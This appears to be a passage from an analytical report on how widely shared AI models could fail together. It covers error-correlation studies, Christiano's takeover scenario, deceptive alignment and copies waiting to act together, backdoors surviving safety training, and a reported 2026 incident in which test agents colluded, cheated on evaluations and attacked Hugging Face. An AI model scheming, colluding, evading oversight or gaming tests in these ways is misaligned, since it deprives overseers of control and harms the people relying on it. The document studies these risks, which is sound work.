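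Kim and colleagues' résumé test has a milder form of the same problem. Twenty models rated how well applicants fitted jobs, and the errors of a typical pair from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Each error is the model's rating minus a human rater's, so any mistake by the rater raises the correlation.

Better evidence in Spiro's study is that all three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave much of that bias in place. The models are now old, they answered a single wording of each question, and some may have seen the outcomes in training. But removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlations.

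### Simulated markets of AI traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* had seven models trade a simulated share in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, and capable models from different companies correlated more strongly than weaker models from the same company.

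The finding about capability is stronger than the one about companies. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but its 21 pairs cover only seven of them. Only three of those pairs can be from the same company, which is too few to rule out a fairly large company effect. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, and this makes the statistics look more certain than they are. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, and the largest was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

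The paper also simulated whole markets. A share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and AI agents replaced a growing share of them. With accurate information, the agents agreed with each other and were right, so prices followed the true value more closely as the number of agents rose.

The researchers then told every agent, in identical commentary, that the true value was 25–30% lower than the displayed figure, and instructed it to trade on the lower one. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

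Part of this is the agents following instructions, so the experiment measures vulnerability to false information better than it measures the models' own mistakes. Each market used only one model, so the experiment didn't test whether mixing models from different companies would have done better. The paper's theory predicts that mixing would remove errors specific to one model but not those that come from information every agent receives. Switching models would not help an insurer if the old and new models both accepted the same forged repair bill.

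### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more capable models behave more alike, and so did the trading study. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models had more distinctive failures on code. The least similar pair in their tests was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

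The results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer when both failed, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests, regardless of their output. Two strong models might seldom fail on the same question and still choose the same tempting wrong answer when they do. Mistakes in an answer key would also make strong models look alike, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error.

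One pair of models can have errors that are more correlated than another pair's and still make the same mistake less often. Suppose two weak models each get 40% of questions wrong, are both wrong on 16%, and give the same wrong answer on 45% of those. They share a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions. Two strong models might each be wrong on 10%, both be wrong on 6%, and give the same wrong answer on 75% of those, which comes to 4.5% of all questions. A deployer should usually prefer the strong pair, even though its errors are far more correlated. The drawback is that users will get less warning from disagreement between the models when an answer is wrong.

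### Predicting which models fail together

Customers can't inspect most companies' training data, but they can collect a model's answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested whether the way two models write predicts whether they will fail together on other tasks.

Tieman and Markou gave 38 models, including several from 2026, 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each. They compared answers using a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. They then repeated the calculation on scrambled copies of the texts to find how much of the similarity came from using the same characters equally often. Removing that part left a measure of how similarly the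 models put text together.

They then tested all 703 pairs of models on ten sets of questions. For the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, they estimated the expected agreement on each question from the wrong answers of the other 36 models. This is a stricter test of whether errors are correlated than Kim and colleagues' test, whose baseline doesn't account for tempting answers.

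Pairs of models whose writing was less alike shared fewer failures, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association between difference in writing and shared failure averaged −0.216 and was negative in all ten sets. Shared failure was 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 in the least similar, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared failure.

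The effect is consistent but small. An association of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation left after removing the effects of accuracy and meaning. Even the least similar pairs failed together more than expected. The study compared only pairs and did not test whether a group chosen this way gives better answers. A deployer might use the method to shortlist a second supplier, but should then test the candidates on its own work.

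### What a second model can catch

Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 claims through two companies' models, and a person reads any claim on which the models disagree. Each model misreads 100 claims, and each claim has three possible wrong readings. The first column assumes that the models' errors are independent. The second assumes, for illustration, that half of each model's errors fall on the same claims, and uses the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

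| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claims both models misread | 10 | 50 |
| Claims both misread in the same way | 3 | 30 |
| Claims a person has to read | 187 | 120 |

If the two models' errors were independent, the comparison would catch 97 of the 100 mistakes that the insurer's main model makes. Because the errors overlap, it catches 70, which leaves 30 hidden mistakes when an insurer that assumed independence would expect three. The comparison is still a large improvement, and it requires only a second model and 120 readings.

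The second model catches no errors if the insurer keeps it on standby for outages, and it is less useful if it only grades the first model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. The effect was larger for models from the same company. An insurer that uses a judge model to estimate its error rate should have people check a sample of the answers the judge accepted.

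Splitting an industry between two suppliers can reduce the number of defects that affect every firm without reducing the total number of failures. This is different from having each firm use both suppliers. Suppose 1,000 insurers all use one model with four defects, each of which affects all 1,000 when it surfaces. Half of them then move to another company's model, which also has four defects, one of them shared with the first model. Six defects now affect 500 insurers each, and one affects all 1,000. Counting one failure for each insurer a defect affects, the total is 4,000 in both cases, but only one defect affects every insurer instead of four.

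Whether this is safer depends on how many insurers spare staff can cover at once. If they can cover 600, only one defect causes a crisis instead of four. If they can cover only 200, all seven defects do, although six of the crises are smaller. Two suppliers would then be too few, and adding more helps only while the new models share few defects with the old ones.

### From tests to real work

None of these studies measured models' errors in live use, where the correlation could easily be lower. Every model in a test gets the same questions, whereas two insurers send different claims with different instructions, and their staff correct some of the results. Open-ended work also offers more ways to be wrong than a list of four options. For example, most of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues collected were each produced by only one model.

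There are also reasons to expect a higher correlation. Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on edge cases, and unusual inputs probably cause many of the most damaging mistakes in practice. Deployers often receive the same forms, news reports and government guidance, so an ambiguity in one document can mislead all of their models. Tieman and Markou measured writing on one set of prompts and failure on another, so their results are some evidence that similarity carries over between tasks.

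Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, which is closer to real work than an exam. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so shared error may explain only part of the gap.

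People may also resist a shared error. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human forecasts moved no closer to the models' forecasts than their improving accuracy would explain. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are much better than most people at judging when to ignore a model.

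A deployer can measure the overlap in errors on its own work with a small test. An insurer could run 1,000 settled claims through its current model and a candidate second model, and compare both with what experienced staff decided. If each model is wrong on 5% of claims and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same two or three claims. If the insurer found 20 instead, the second model would be a poor check on the first, and staff could read those 20 to learn what kind of claim still needs a person.

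## Could a widely used misaligned model fail everywhere at once?

Running two models on settled claims can reveal mistakes that both routinely make. But a misaligned model that did careful work for years and stopped only once nobody could manage without it would pass this test, as would every copy of it.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how many automated systems could go wrong together across a whole economy, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Once people depend on those systems heavily enough, they can't recover from such a failure.

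### Christiano's account

Developers train a model by adjusting it many times and keeping the changes that improve its score. Some of the resulting behaviour might favour gaining influence. Christiano worries that an influence-seeking model would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more work.

He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. More influence makes many different aims easier to achieve, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle on the intended behaviour before it is capable enough to fake it.

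Influence-seeking systems would at first spread by being useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would fix these problems as they arose, and Christiano points out that if they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would justify an expensive response.

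Eventually people would depend on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system would gain more by controlling the aftermath of a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects cooperation to end during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave and make the crisis worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training and start to fail, and frightened people make mistakes as well. When the crisis is over, the influence-seeking systems are still there, and people can probably no longer get rid of them.

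The loss of control could also be quiet. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and any attempt to respond might run into the same problem.

Christiano says any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The steps in his own picture are still worth separating, because not all of them depend on many deployers using the same model.

| Step | Does it need shared weights? | What would be enough |
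|---|---|---|
| Training produces an unintended aim | No | Similar training methods at several companies |
| The systems spread | No | Being useful |
| People can no longer recover | No | Heavy reliance on automation of any kind |
| Many systems turn against their users together | Not strictly, but they help a great deal | Several models that see the same opportunity |
| The failure spreads to other systems | No | Connections between systems, and unfamiliar conditions |

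Shared weights matter most when many systems would have to turn against humans at the same time. Copies with the same aims would probably reach the same judgement from the same news, so they might act together without communicating. Models from different companies might all recognise a war as a good time to act, but each would have its own aim, and one might do better by exposing another than by joining it.

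The last step doesn't require misalignment, since an honest system can also fail in conditions absent from its training. Christiano says the concern applies even to a messy economy of many interacting systems. Having several suppliers would therefore not remove the concern, but it would make the hardest step harder.

### Would similar systems be misaligned together?

Some alignment researchers go further than Christiano and expect the most advanced systems to be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. They expect most organisations to license and adapt an existing system instead of training their own. A government that insists on training its own will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and a misaligned generation could pass on its aims. By the time less careful groups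 can afford to train an equivalent system, the leading systems should be well ahead.

If the advanced AI systems in use were all copies of one misaligned model, people would have no aligned systems to defend them. The copies could easily cooperate, though this would also make conflicts between AI systems less likely. Developers would get little warning of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as they want only until it can safely stop, because the copies could all wait for the same moment. Developers would therefore have to get the first advanced system right, since they could not rely on learning from its failures.

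Critics reply that "similar" is too vague. Two companies can use the same learning method and still end up with different models, because they train them further on different data for different tasks. Defenders answer that once a model can do almost anything, further training mainly determines which task it does, without changing its aims.

There is some evidence against that answer. Betley and colleagues, whose experiment Dung and Mai (2025) cite in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that they then misbehaved in many unrelated areas. So extra training can change a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. If a law firm accidentally caused such a change in its own copy, that copy could be misaligned while the others were fine, which is the mixture that the argument rules out. If the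 provider caused it, every customer would get the altered model.

Similarity doesn't guarantee easy cooperation either. Humans are very alike and still fight. Two identical copies of a model could conflict if they served different users, such as an insurer and a person making a claim.

The most useful dispute is about whether a coordinated takeover would come without warning. Critics say the no-warning claim assumes a sudden jump in ability, from hardly being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out the takeover. If ability grows gradually, some systems should try too early and get caught. Defenders compare the copies of a model to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew can judge its strength before it is strong enough to win, so it can stay quiet until then, and no sudden jump is needed.

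The mutiny comparison shows that discontinuity isn't necessary, but it covers only attempts to take control. Many smaller deceptions, such as persuading an executive to hand over a company's money, would also benefit a misaligned model. People should see some of these before an attempt to take control, unless the model had no use for small gains or expected that being caught would set it back too much. It is less certain that people would respond strongly enough.

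### Do the safeguards fail together?

Different companies can each produce a misaligned model if their safeguards share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai ask whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, any one of which would be enough, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

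Modest correlation is nearly as damaging. With a beta factor of only 0.1, the shared cause alone makes all ten fail in 1% of cases, a hundred million times more often than if they failed independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general conditions that might defeat them, such as early deceptive alignment, sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems colluding with one another. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already build models:

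- People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- Another AI rates the answers, using written principles.
- A weaker supervisor, human or AI, trains a more capable model.

The first is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. For example, all three would work less well if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it.

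Alignment techniques with different weaknesses tend to put developers at a competitive disadvantage. One proposal is an AI that only explains and predicts, without pursuing goals, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies that fear falling behind would probably all choose the techniques that disadvantage them least. Rival models could then have the same hidden fault even if they share no weights.

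A combination that needs fewer resources would have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and would also alter the activity inside the model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model that the second method could miss, and the second method avoids several of debate's weaknesses. But both depend on the model applying what it learned in alignment training to new situations. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness, which is worrying because Christiano expects the failure to come in unfamiliar conditions.

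These results come from reasoning about the techniques, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Counting weaknesses doesn't show how likely each one is. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring after deployment, which may fail under different conditions. An experiment they cite by Hubinger and colleagues provides better evidence. In it, several standard techniques used together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

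### How gradual reliance can lead to one critical moment

No deployer in Christiano's account has to make a large or reckless decision. For example, AI might do 5% of an industry's work in the first year and five percentage points more each year after that. The people who could take work back at short notice might be able to cover 40% of the industry's work in the first year and four points less each year after that, as some retire and others lose practice.

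| Year | Work done by AI | Work that people could take back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 15% | 32% |
| 4 | 20% | 28% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% |

In the fifth year, the industry can no longer cope with losing all its AI at once, even though every firm has made the same small change as in earlier years. People may also lose track of what the systems do. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano notes that many fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand. Learning a field well enough to deploy AI in it may itself be automated.

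Ordinary faults happen by chance, and crossing the critical threshold only makes them more damaging. A misaligned model might wait until the threshold is crossed before acting, depending partly on what will replace it. If its replacement will arrive soon and have different aims, it loses little by acting now, even with only a 10% chance of success. That attempt would probably fail and alert everybody. If its successors will share its aims, it can wait until its chance is 90%. Similar aims across generations could therefore make the first serious attempt much more dangerous.

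### A change behind the service

The model behind a service can change in a day, even if people have come to rely on the service over years. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

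Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on the 29th that paying users would follow later that day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

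OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have shown their combined effect.

OpenAI tested the finished model. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

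That trial shows a weakness of staged deployment, which CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update. The small group of users who get an update first will notice a crash, but they may not notice a fault they like. A misaligned model that had learned to please its testers would pass such a trial in the same way.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but said the longer one resembled a good outage report, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison fits the speed of the repair, though it helped that the behaviour was easy to see.

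The update shows that a provider can give a very large number of people a changed model before anyone knows how it behaves at that scale. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had no particular reason to check for it. However, the update involved no hidden aim, and OpenAI's explanation covers only ChatGPT, not the companies that build its models into their own products.

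### The agents that joined one attack

An incident in July 2026 comes closer to misaligned systems acting together. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents in an environment meant to isolate most of them from one another. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*.

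This happened in one company's evaluation, not across deployers. OpenAI says the model that drove the activity came from a group of research models it had not intended to release. The agents also faced similar tests in the same environment, while a thousand organisations would give their copies different work. Nobody has observed copies of a released model turning against many customers together.

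The incident does show that many agents can join in something their developer did not intend. Shared weights may have helped, but the agents also persuaded each other. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated over the group's request, then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Copies at a law firm and an insurer could not persuade each other this way unless both had access to a shared place to post. About 500 of the agents that used the board did not join the attack, so even very similar agents in constant contact did not all behave the same way.

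### Different prompts, tools and permissions

Organisations that deploy a model control much of what their copies can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the danger by controlling where an organisation uses a model, what the model could affect from there, and what it has permission to do. None of this requires knowing the model's aims. If 900 of a thousand organisations let their copies only read and draft, and the other 100 let them send money or messages, a misaligned model could do immediate damage at those 100.

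Restricting a model's permissions does more to limit the harm from its failures than to keep its copies from failing together. Permissions are also likely to become similar across companies, since those that buy the same agent product will often keep its default settings. People usually give a system more freedom as it proves reliable, so a misaligned model that behaved well would tend to gain permissions over time.

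Giving copies of a model different prompts protects less against simultaneous failure than it appears to. Most ordinary errors are triggered by unusual inputs, which reach different deployers at different times. But news of a war could reach every copy that reads email or searches the web within a day, and could be the signal for many of them to change their behaviour. There is also some evidence that bad behaviour carries over between tasks. OpenAI's agents cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet as well as on cybersecurity tests. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told reporters that this was more concerning than cheating in only one subject.

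### Would early failures give warning?

Wide use makes rare misbehaviour easier to find. Suppose a million copies of a model each do 100 tasks a day, and a hidden fault appears once in ten million tasks. A developer that tested the model on 100,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. After release, it would appear about ten times a day.

If some copies of a misaligned model slipped and revealed the problem, shared weights would be an advantage, because one confirmed case is evidence about every copy. With a hundred unrelated models, investigators would have to catch each one separately. This is a good reply to the claim that similar systems would give no warning, but it works only for slips, and a model that deliberately waited to misbehave would make few or none.

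Someone also has to notice the slip and recognise what it means. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, although the company was running the tests itself. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A law firm that used a model to sort its email would be far less likely to notice a similar failure.

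After learning of the incident, OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said she was not sure another warning would come before it was too late, which is a judgement about how fast AI will advance in the following months. The incident is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that there would be no warning, since these agents acted long before they could have gained anything lasting.

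Acting on a warning becomes more disruptive as reliance grows. A provider that discovered a dangerous aim in a widely used model would want to switch it off everywhere, which would cause the same sudden loss as any other withdrawal. OpenAI could go back to the earlier GPT-4o, which was available and free of the fault. Going back would help much less if the earlier versions came from the same training and may have the same aim. In the fifth year of the example, the industry could not manage without AI while engineers looked for a safe replacement, so the provider would face strong pressure to leave the model running.

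### How many copies would it take?

The harm from an outage depends largely on how many deployers it hits, but if a model misbehaves deliberately, a few copies with access to critical systems could do most of the damage. If one copy in a thousand acted against its users, there would be a thousand such copies in a million. Perhaps only 50 of those would have access to payment systems or power equipment, but that could be enough to start the kind of local shock that Christiano describes.

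Differences in how copies of a model are used are less reassuring than they may seem. If prompts and permissions stopped 99.9% of copies from misbehaving, the correlation between any two copies would be very low, but a dangerous number could still misbehave on the same day. Limiting which copies can reach critical equipment would help more than making the average copy slightly less likely to misbehave.

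The other 999,000 copies might report what they saw, but a provider could not safely assume that they would. Christiano expects that defences against influence-seeking systems will have to be automated, and will then be open to the same problem. METR's investigation has already faced a mild form of it. Its three-person team did not have time to read the records by hand, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. According to Mother Jones, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one.

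## Is concentration a separate route to criticality?

If 50 organisations let a misaligned model control their payment systems, the danger comes mainly from the access they gave it. A sceptic could argue that every danger of shared models has the same source, and that some deployers simply rely on the model too much.

On this reductive view, aggregate criticality is the sum of each deployer's ordinary dependence. Suppose a thousand organisations each lose £10,000 on a day when their model fails, and each has a 1% chance of such a day. Their expected loss is £100,000 a day, whether the failures are independent or always happen together. The remedy on this view is for each organisation to check the model's answers, limit what the model can access and keep people who can do the work without it. Once they all do this, a shared failure does little damage, however many models there are.

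Much of the record fits this view. The airlines that stopped flying in July 2024 had each let CrowdStrike change software at the core of their computers, and a careful audit of one airline could have found that risk.

### What adding up leaves out

Organisations' expected losses can be added together only if the harm a failure does to each one is the same however many others fail that day. Once they run out of shared help, each additional failure makes the harm worse.

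Correlation is also a property of a group of deployers rather than of any one deployer. Suppose two organisations each fail on 1% of days. Over ten years, they would probably never fail on the same day if their failures were independent, but would do so about four times if the correlation were 0.1. An auditor who read only one organisation's records could not tell whether the failures were correlated.

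Comparing firms can mislead too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about groups of AI agents, points out that agents with the same blind spot can appear to confirm each other's answers. Similarly, an insurer that compares its refusal rate with the industry average will see nothing odd if its rivals use the same model. The Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous answers to ambiguous or new questions as a possible warning.

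Shelby writes, "Concentration converts individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability." Each deployer may have good reasons for choosing a model, but none sees how many others depend on it. An insurer that picks a less accurate model to make the industry more varied pays for the extra mistakes itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### Four cases

The two views can be compared by varying how much each deployer relies on a model and whether they all use the same one.

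| Reliance of each deployer | Models in use | Verdict from adding up dependence | Verdict if concentration also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | Critical | Critical |
| High | Many | As bad as with one model | Less dangerous than with one model |
| Low | One | Not critical | Possibly critical |
| Low | Many | Not critical | Not critical |

"Many" here means models that fail independently. Tieman and Markou warn that the number of providers can overstate how many such models there are, and that a useful audit has to compare the models' behaviour and check the result against actual failures.

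Suppose 50 insurers have all let their claims staff go and now rely on AI models. Each would be in trouble if its model failed, whether or not the others used the same one, so their total dependence would be the same either way. But if each used a different model, one model's failure would leave the other 49 insurers working, and staffing agencies would have only one client in difficulty. Concentration isn't necessary for criticality, though. A power company could make a model critical by letting it run the grid, even if nobody else used that model.

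Whether concentration is a separate route to criticality depends on what happens when organizations share one model but each relies on it only a little. Suppose a town has ten pharmacies that all use the same model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. With the model, each pharmacy fills 200 prescriptions a day and could fill 220. Without it, the staff check by hand and fill 160.

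If one pharmacy loses the model, it turns away 40 customers a day, and the other nine have room for 180. An auditor could fairly rate that pharmacy's reliance as low. The town can also cope if three lose the model, because they turn away 120 customers a day and the other seven have room for 140. If all ten lose it, 400 people a day go without their medicine. A five-day outage at all ten leaves a backlog of 2,000 prescriptions, which would take ten days to clear.

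Each pharmacy could fix this for itself by employing enough people to check 200 prescriptions a day by hand, so fixing every deployer would fix the whole system. But no pharmacy has much reason to pay for this, because its neighbours can cover for it on an ordinary bad day, and the customers would suffer most if the neighbours couldn't.

The pharmacies could instead divide themselves among four models, with at most three pharmacies using each. If the models failed independently, the town could cope with losing any one of them, even though each pharmacy would rely on AI as much as before. This suggests that individual dependence is not the whole problem.

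A defender of the reductive view can reply that the auditor should have assumed the neighbours might fail too, and that each pharmacy's reliance would then have been high all along. This is reasonable, but it makes a pharmacy's rating depend on what other pharmacies buy. If only three pharmacies used the model in January and all ten used it in June, the first three would go from low to high without changing anything. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because somebody has to count the users of each model, and no pharmacy can do that alone.

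The reductive view is right about some cases where many users each rely only a little on the same model. If a thousand law firms lose their email sorter and each firm's own staff work late to make up for it, the total harm is just the sum of a thousand small harms.

Hiring gives the best field evidence against the view that concentration reduces to other routes to criticality. Each employer that used pymetrics could have ignored its recommendations, and none ran short of anything, yet more applicants than expected were not recommended to any employer they applied to. But weak applications may explain part of the harm, which fell well short of criticality.

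*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common-mode failure from propagation, in which trouble in one service causes trouble in another. If all ten pharmacies lose the model together, that is a common-mode failure. If three lose it and their customers overwhelm a fourth, the trouble has propagated. The paper warns that correlation alone doesn't demonstrate a cascade, and that widespread failure doesn't necessarily threaten human survival. The argument that concentration is a separate route to criticality requires neither a cascade nor a threat to human survival, only enough simultaneous failures to do harm that people can't contain or reverse in time.

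### Three further objections

One objection is that the shared weak point is the cloud or the chips rather than the models. Shelby notes that the infrastructure that model companies rely on is even more concentrated than the companies themselves. In *AI in Government* (2025), a blogger writing as prue points out that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in their built-in software could disable systems from several AI companies at once.

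The objection is right about some outages, such as the one in Memphis in September 2026. But a defect in a model's weights is present on every cloud that runs the model, and the June withdrawal made Fable 5 unavailable while the underlying computers kept working. If the shared point of failure is in the clouds or chips, concentration still matters, but regulators would need to count their users as well. Providers could help to measure how often failures begin at each layer by recording the layer in their outage reports.

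From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required that at least two factories be able to make each critical component in military electronics. This protected it against losing a factory but not against a fault in a design that both factories used. Similarly, running one model on two clouds protects against losing a cloud but not against a fault in the model. prue suggests that government agencies go further and use chips from several companies.

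Another objection is that users can switch models, which is a good reply for a single organisation but a weaker one when many need to switch at once. The leading model changes often, and an organisation that relies on a model only lightly should find it easy to leave. But suppose a vendor needs a day to move a customer to another model and can move 50 customers a day. A customer who asks on an ordinary day waits one day, but if 1,000 ask on the same morning, they wait 10.5 days on average. Switching also doesn't help people who don't know the model is wrong. How much switching helps is mostly an empirical question, since it depends on how fast deployers can move, how much spare capacity rivals have and how soon anyone notices a fault.

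The best of the three objections is that one model is easier to secure than many. Suppose each model has one serious defect, experts have 60 months of working time to look for these defects, and each month of work on a model has a 5% chance of finding its defect. If everyone uses the same model, the experts can spend all their time on it, and its defect has about a 4.6% chance of surviving. If they divide their time equally among ten models, each model's defect has about a 74% chance of surviving. A deployer is therefore about 16 times as likely to be using a defective model when there are ten models as when there is one.

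However, the ten models' defects would usually surface at different times, while a defect in the single model could hurt everyone at once. Whether one model is safer overall depends on how much worse simultaneous harm is. The calculation also assumes that the experts are looking for the right kind of defect. For example, spending more time on GPT-4o's standard evaluations would not have revealed its sycophancy.

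A provider can add safeguards around a single model, but they help only to the extent that they don't all fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several independent layers of defence for AI, while noting that such layers may do less to manage systemic risks than to manage accidents or misuse. Comparing serious defects per user in widely used and rarely used models could partly answer whether concentration improves security, but it would not determine how much weight to give the worst case.

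### Who treats it as a risk of its own

Several reports already list concentration separately, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in the series that the 2026 report continues, has a section on "market concentration risks and single points of failure". It warns that one model could influence decisions across many organisations and sectors, by accident or because someone exploits it, and that a few companies or governments could use AI to control people.

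The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that when hospitals, banks and other essential services all use the same few models, a problem with one model could cause "systemic failures". It also says there is little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI, which makes the risk hard for policymakers to address.

Both reports discuss the power of a few companies together with the chance that many users fail together, but either can occur without the other. Thousands of organisations could run copies of an open model that no company controls and still share its defects. A company could also dominate the market and raise its prices while every customer kept a working fallback. The 2026 report has no separate section on market concentration, but it warns that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure and adds that separately built models may share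 weaknesses.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* under "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures", which is closer to the argument about the pharmacies. They expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents if current trends continue. They call those models "critical nodes" and warn that the agents built on them will share failure modes, security flaws and biases. These reports show that experts take the risk seriously, but listing it separately doesn't establish how large it is or that ordinary dependence can't explain it.

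### The AI Act's reach criterion

The EU's AI Act goes further by making a model's number of users a legal criterion. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model can enter this class because of its capabilities, which the law presumes are sufficient if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Under Article 52, the European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users.

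One of those criteria is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. According to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, the law presumes a high impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no threshold. Passing 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the class, because under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, the Commission should weigh the criteria together, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

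It is less clear whether reach could be enough without advanced capabilities. Recital 111 describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A recital helps to interpret a law but doesn't override its articles, so the provider of a less capable but widely used model would have grounds to object to being classified on reach alone. The reach criterion would matter most for such models, since the computation threshold already covers many of the most capable ones.

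The threshold counts users, so it is a poor measure of how much they need the model. Fifty insurers that use a model to handle claims and have no claims staff are far below it, while 10,000 firms that sort email with a model would reach it. The threshold may also miss users who reach the model through a vendor. If a vendor sells a claims tool to 500 insurers, the model's provider might count only one business user.

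Röttger and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that companies offering a model through an app or an API report its user numbers every month, so that regulators can add them up. They suggest that reach should perhaps count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. Their measure includes only people who interact with a model directly, so it would leave out a job applicant whom a model rejects or a householder whose claim it misreads.

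Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on biases that influence each user slightly but together affect public opinion. They think such risks are almost certainly occurring already, but that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". This isn't strong evidence against aggregate criticality, because they don't cover the use of models in infrastructure, healthcare and finance.

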